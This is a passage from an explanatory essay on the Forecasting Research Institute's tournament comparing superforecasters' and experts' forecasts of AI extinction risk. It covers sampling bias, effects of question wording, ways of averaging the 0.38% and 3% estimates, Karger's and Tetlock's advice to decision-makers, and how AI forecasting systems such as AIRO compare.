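Any comparison between the groups also depends on whom FRI recruited. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with their time and money, and many consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity. The experts' higher forecasts could therefore partly reflect the views of one social circle.

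Someone who studied AI and became worried would have a good reason to attend a meetup, so attendance does not prove bias. Karger said that the experts' forecasts were roughly in line with earlier expert surveys, and that some of the most worried specialists may not have joined because they were too busy trying to reduce the risks. But he called the group a convenience sample and acknowledged that its members were younger than most people's idea of an expert. He would prefer to start from a defined population, as AI Impacts does when it surveys researchers who have published computer science papers.

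Experts were also more likely to drop out: 51% did, compared with 19% of superforecasters. Karger considered this a serious problem for measuring how much people changed their minds, but a smaller one for the final medians, because the participants who stayed had changed so little. That argument doesn't account for specialists who never applied.

By contrast, three superforecasters told Karger they were declining to take part because they thought the risks negligible and the experts wrong. If many others stayed away for the same reason, the superforecasters' median is too high and the real gap is wider than FRI found. Those three alone would make little difference, since adding three very low forecasts to a group this large would move the median by only one or two places in the ranking.

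Some participants doubted that they deserved the "superforecaster" label. The superforecasters as a group did far better than the public on the resolved questions, but so did the experts, so the label did little to identify the best forecasters in this tournament.

Some good forecasters give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. A commenter under FRI's announcement cited the forecasting group Samotsvety and the forecasting platform Metaculus, which had both performed very well in a public contest. The commenter admitted that these were a few hand-picked examples, with social ties that might explain their views. Still, they are a reason not to treat the superforecasters' 0.38% as the forecast of all skilled generalists.

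### How the wording changes the numbers

FRI also surveyed several hundred members of the public. Their median estimates were a 2% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and a 5% chance from any cause, both between those of the two XPT groups. FRI then showed the same people a list of eight or ten unlikely events with their actual probabilities and asked again. The median for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to one in 30 million, although respondents had learned nothing new about AI. The median for any cause fell to one in 15 million.

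Neither set of answers is obviously right. People who rarely deal with small probabilities may write "2%" to mean "very unlikely", and a list of examples could help them say what they mean. The list could also bias their answers downward. When FRI removed the lowest examples in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest number that remained.

An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, argued that the XPT's participants were probably less affected than the public, because the experts had mostly formed views beforehand and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's could still matter enormously. By September 2024, FRI had not repeated the experiment with either group. But both groups gave about 0.004% for natural extinction risks, so they were willing to use very small numbers when they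 had historical rates to work from.

If a different format lowered both groups' AI forecasts a hundredfold, the superforecasters' would fall to 0.0038% and the experts' to 0.03%. The experts' forecast would still be about eight times as high, but many policies that look worthwhile at either original figure would no longer look worthwhile. If the format affected one group more than the other, part of the gap would come from how FRI asked the question.

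### What the 2030 questions can add

The next XPT questions to resolve involve forecasts made about eight years ahead. Their topics include the arrival of advanced AI, spending on computer research, labor force participation in rich countries, and global temperature. Once they resolve, FRI can check whether the participants who did well on questions due by 2024 also do well over eight years, and whether those who do well at this longer range hold different views about extinction from the rest.

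Some of these questions won't show which group forecasts better. Both groups expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, so they will score about the same whatever happens. Avoiding extinction until 2030 will also be very weak evidence, because it shifts the odds between the 0.38% and 3% forecasts by only about 0.3% if those risks are spread evenly over the years to 2100.

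The question about Nick Bostrom and artificial general intelligence (1% from superforecasters, 9% from experts) is more informative. A "yes" would be good evidence that the experts had better anticipated the pace of AI, or at least Bostrom's opinion of it, but much weaker evidence for their extinction forecast. Even when FRI asked both groups to assume that AI would transform the world by 2070, their extinction forecasts stayed about sixfold apart. Superforecasters surprised by AI's arrival would have reason to raise their extinction estimate, but they could accept that they had been wrong about the date and still expect humanity to survive.

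## Does combining the groups solve the problem, and what do Karger and Tetlock advise?

Someone who can't tell which group to follow could combine their forecasts, which works well on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that on the XPT's 38 resolved questions, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. If scores follow a bell curve, that gain would move someone from the middle of the ranking past about a third of the other participants. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, so using the median improved accuracy more than five times as much as choosing the best group over the worst.

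The median forecast did much less well against simple rules. There was only weak evidence that it beat assuming no change, and it did not beat extending the current trend.

### Errors that averaging leaves in place

A median cancels mistakes that differ from person to person, because one guess that is too high and another that is too low hardly move the middle of the group. The median can't correct a mistake that most of the group makes in the same direction.

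Suppose each person's error has two parts of equal typical size, one unique to that person and one shared by everyone. Averaging 100 forecasts removes nearly all of the unique part and none of the shared part, so the typical error falls by about 29%. Adding another 10,000 people would barely reduce it further.

Combining two groups has the same limit. When the truth lies outside both forecasts, their average is closer to it than the worse forecast but further than the better one. The midpoint of the XPT groups' forecasts for the 2024 cost of green hydrogen was $4.00 per kilogram, further from the actual $7.50 than the superforecasters' forecast was. For AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025, the midpoint was worse than the experts' forecast.

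Forecasts of AI progress seem especially prone to shared error. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, while experts had underestimated it by less. A good general record for crowds doesn't rule out such errors. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts in which collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

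### Averaging 0.38% and 3%

For AI extinction by 2100, the arithmetic mean of the two medians is 1.7%. This is the right answer for someone who thinks that one of the groups has the correct probability and that either group is equally likely to be right.

Another common rule is to take the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 3% means odds of 3 to 97, or 0.0309, and 0.38% means odds of 0.0038. The square root of their product is 0.0109, which is a probability of about 1.1%. This rule suits someone who sees both figures as noisy estimates of the same quantity, each as likely to be three times too high as three times too low.

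Either rule can give one group more weight than the other:

| Weight on experts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 80% | 2.5% | 2.0% |

The arithmetic and geometric means differ most when one forecast is extremely low. Suppose the superforecasters had said one in 30 million, the public's median after seeing a list of unlikely events. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean would be 1.5% and the geometric mean about 0.003%. The geometric mean would depend heavily on whether people can tell one in a million from one in a billion, which is one of the things researchers know least about.

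Taking the median of everyone in the tournament would still involve a choice about how much weight to give each group. With 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts answering, superforecasters would make up three quarters of the pool only because FRI recruited more of them.

Both rules also assume that the answer lies between the two forecasts, but it can lie above or below both even if both groups reason perfectly. Suppose the groups start with the same estimate and each then learns something the other doesn't know. A person with both sets of evidence should make both adjustments. If the starting estimate was 0.1%, both groups found reasons to raise it, and the combined estimate would be about 10.5%. If it was 10%, both found reasons to lower it, and the combined estimate would be about 0.1%. Neither figure is a realistic estimate, because the XPT groups had spent months discussing the same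 arguments and their evidence overlapped a great deal.

### Karger's advice

Karger also resists a compromise. In his 2024 interview with Rodriguez and Harris, he said which group to trust depends on the kind of period we are in. Superforecasters have been accurate on geopolitical questions in fairly normal times, so they are the natural choice if the future resembles those times. If AI is changing so fast that only people at the frontier understand it, the experts are the better choice.

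Rodriguez admitted that she would have favoured the superforecasters before seeing the results. When she saw their low forecasts, she wanted to move towards the experts, and she was suspicious of that reaction. Anyone who picks a group after seeing the forecasts risks choosing the one that already agrees with them. Karger said the tournament had not much changed his own strongly held beliefs about the risks.

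The experts' advantage in forecasting AI benchmarks may not extend to forecasting how societies will respond to AI. Nardo (2026) makes this point about people with good records on AI in *Forecasting alpha is running out*. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, an early AI scenario, most of the technical forecasts held up, but most of the political and cultural ones did not. Karger's case for each group can therefore be partly right.

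He objected to treating the two groups' medians as the ends of a range that must contain the true risk. People may be bad at distinguishing very small probabilities, in which case the risk could be lower than either forecast. It could also be higher than both if the most worried specialists did not take part.

He advised making the decision twice, once with 0.3% and once with 3%. If the answer is the same, the choice between the groups doesn't matter. If the answer changes, the decision-maker should be less confident in the decision. He cited Clancy's study of the returns to science as an example of research that shows how its conclusions depend on the forecasts.

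### When the answer changes

Karger's test can identify a fragile decision, but it gives no guidance on what to do next. A funder willing to pay $10,000 per life would back the $100 billion programme to remove a tenth of the AI extinction risk only on the experts' forecast. Averaging the two groups' forecasts doesn't settle the decision, because the answer depends on which mean the funder uses. The programme costs about $7,400 per life under the arithmetic mean, so the funder should pay, but about $11,600 under the geometric mean, so the funder should refuse.

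The funder would do better to work out where the decision changes. The programme becomes worthwhile at an extinction risk of 1.25%. The funder should therefore back it if the experts deserve at least a third of the weight using the arithmetic mean, or about 57% using the geometric mean. Someone who can't defend an exact weight may still be confident that the right one is above or below the threshold.

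Acknowledging more uncertainty doesn't by itself settle a yes-or-no choice. If the funder cares only about the expected number of lives saved, a wide range of possible risks averaging 1.7% leads to the same choice as a narrow range with the same average. The width matters when the funder can learn something before committing everything, for instance by paying for a small first stage. But waiting is a poor default, because the delay could do great harm if the experts are right.

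Karger also suggested looking for agreement about actions. People whose risk estimates differ tenfold might still support the same policies, such as legal liability for harm caused by AI systems. This was a conjecture, but FRI could test it by asking both groups about specific proposals. The approach would help most with cheap measures, because an expensive programme is more likely to divide people whose estimates differ that much.

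### What Tetlock's work adds

In 2022, Karger and Tetlock wrote a proposal with Pavel Atanasov that leaves more room for compromise. They wanted forecasters to compare their estimates with those of prominent experts, prediction markets and statistical models. If the gap was large, forecasters should balance deference ("what do they know we don't?") against skepticism ("what do we know they don't?"), then invite the other side to agree in advance on what evidence would change each side's mind.

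This compromise comes after people have found out why they disagree, so it differs from averaging two medians. The advice is for forecasters who can question each other, whereas Karger's later advice is for readers who have only the published numbers. The two are compatible, but the earlier plan has been hard to carry out. Both men co-wrote the study described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, where eight weeks of discussion left the concerned group at 20% and the skeptics at 0.12%. To agree on a figure in between, at least one side would have had to abandon most of what it believed.

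In 2022, Karger and his co-authors expected superforecasters to forecast more accurately than specialists, but this did not happen on the XPT's first resolved questions. They thought specialists might be better at identifying early warning signs, but also more likely to predict events that fitted their theories but did not happen. They gave even odds that mixed teams would beat teams made up of only one kind of forecaster. The XPT can't test this because FRI merged the two kinds of team before the final forecasts.

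Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued that forecasters should report what they believe, and that policymakers should weigh the harm of missing a catastrophe against the harm of a false alarm when they decide. Some people want forecasters to lean towards high estimates because missing a catastrophe is worse. But if a cautious forecaster inflates the probability, a cautious official might add a second margin without knowing about the first. The same concern applies to adopting the experts' 3% just to be safe.

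Tetlock has long been interested in the limits of expertise. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts that in the 1980s Tetlock noticed highly respected analysts disagreeing fundamentally about how the cold war was going. But he doesn't dismiss specialists. The study he led of 25-year forecasts found that they were more accurate on nuclear proliferation but not on border changes, which suggests choosing whom to trust by topic.

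Tetlock has also resisted the idea that society can do without probabilities. In 2013 he began a paper, never finished, with Nassim Taleb, who writes about rare, extreme events and argues for making institutions "anti-fragile", so that they benefit from shocks. According to a footnote in the 2022 proposal, Tetlock did not see anti-fragility as a real alternative to estimating probabilities. Protecting institutions against every extreme risk is very expensive, so someone must set priorities, which requires judging which disasters are more likely. On this argument, a funder with a fragile decision still has to choose a number.

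### Using both groups, or neither

Good Judgment, replying to the 2022 review of superforecasters' and experts' records, recommended using both groups as much as possible. The company has a commercial interest, but the idea is sensible because experts can explain how a technology works and which developments would be alarming, and superforecasters can turn that knowledge into probabilities. Averaging the groups' final numbers makes poor use of these different skills. However, the gap between the groups' forecasts remained in the XPT even though participants had months to learn from each other.

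Others think superforecasters deserve almost no deference on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In an online debate, one critic said good reasons to defer to someone include a strong record on the exact subject, or expertise in a field like mathematics where others can check the answers. The critic argued that neither reason applies to superforecasters on AI, and that they have repeatedly underestimated its progress. A former Metaculus employee added that many forecasters they had spoken to barely knew the arguments for extreme risk.

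The skeptics in FRI's adversarial collaboration knew the other side's case well, so ignorance can't explain the whole disagreement. Requiring a track record on the exact subject would rule out AI experts too, since nobody has one on human extinction. Another participant in the debate pointed out that the question involves AI research, regulation and the spread of technology, and that nobody has a proven record in all three.

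The critic preferred that people develop their own views and judge which arguments are correct. This is reasonable for a specialist with time to study the subject, though someone who already finds the case for AI risk convincing will tend to conclude that those who reject it reason badly. But the lack of a clear expert doesn't give an official who needs an estimate next week any reason to think their own guess is better.

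### AI systems as a third group

AI systems now offer another source of forecasts. ForecastBench tests them on "dataset questions", generated from sources such as economic statistics, and "market questions", taken from forecasting platforms. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems including ones from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's was the first AI system to rank above superforecasters on market questions.

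"Statistically indistinguishable" means the data can't rule out equal accuracy. For Cassi's system, the p-value was 0.41, so if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16, which is stronger evidence of a real difference but still not enough to rule out equal accuracy.

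Good Judgment objected that the human forecasts dated from July 2024 and came from superforecasters working largely alone, with little chance to update. Superforecasters normally work in teams, which makes them more accurate. The company also complained that some "market questions", such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, were unlike the questions that decision-makers ask. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 ForecastBench update argued instead that the comparison was unfair to the AI, because it set one system against the median of a crowd of superforecasters. Both the company's and the commenter's complaints have merit.

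A more serious problem is that AI systems can copy the market's current probability, which they can see for many questions. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked 527 forecasters on the benchmark and found that none reliably beat the market price they were given. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. Good scores on these questions are therefore weak evidence of how well either would do where there was no good price to copy, as on questions about extinction.

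FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but Metaculus already has a more recent comparison of bots with its own professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot, but the claim of rough parity no longer depends on forecasts from 2024.

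AI forecasters may be weaker on the questions that matter most for policy. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), written after talking to FRI staff, describes a test from about a year earlier in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as what would happen to crime if a city cut police funding. The staff thought that AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on these questions. AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, as people have. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, but AI has since solved one.

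### FRI's automated risk forecasts

In September 2026 FRI launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which collects AI models' probability estimates for various catastrophes. The models search the web, select sources to read and submit forecasts with short explanations, and FRI publishes the median forecast. According to FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the first version used GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

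The table compares their forecasts with those LEAP's experts made in May and June 2026 and those from the XPT in 2022. The wording of the questions varied slightly.

| Catastrophe by 2100 | AIRO | LEAP experts | XPT experts | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI | 12.3% | 5% | 12% | 2.13% |
| From any cause | 19% | 10% | 20% | 9% |

AIRO's figures are very close to those of the XPT's experts. This could be a coincidence, or the models could have reached similar conclusions independently. But the models can also find the XPT's results online, and their training text includes many published arguments about AI risk. If AIRO's figures partly repeat the experts' views, it would be a mistake to count them as independent evidence for those views.

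The median of the four models' forecasts also hides large differences. For an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%, although both had done well on general tests of ability. The four models come from only two developers, so their errors may also be correlated.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) calls automated forecasting a "promising supplement to human elicitation". The models can answer hundreds of questions every week, which makes it practical to track how forecasts respond to news or to different assumptions. When FRI asked them to assume unusually fast progress over the next six months, their forecast of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. Such comparisons show which conditions raise the models' risk forecasts, but not whether those forecasts are accurate.

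Matching superforecasters on short-run questions gives readers roughly as much reason to defer to AIRO as they already had to defer to superforecasters. Readers couldn't tell from the superforecasters' record whether 0.38% or 3% was closer to the truth, and they can't tell from an equally good AI record either. Even an AI that clearly beat every human at forecasting next year's elections and interest rates would have no track record on extinction, because no questions about it would have resolved.
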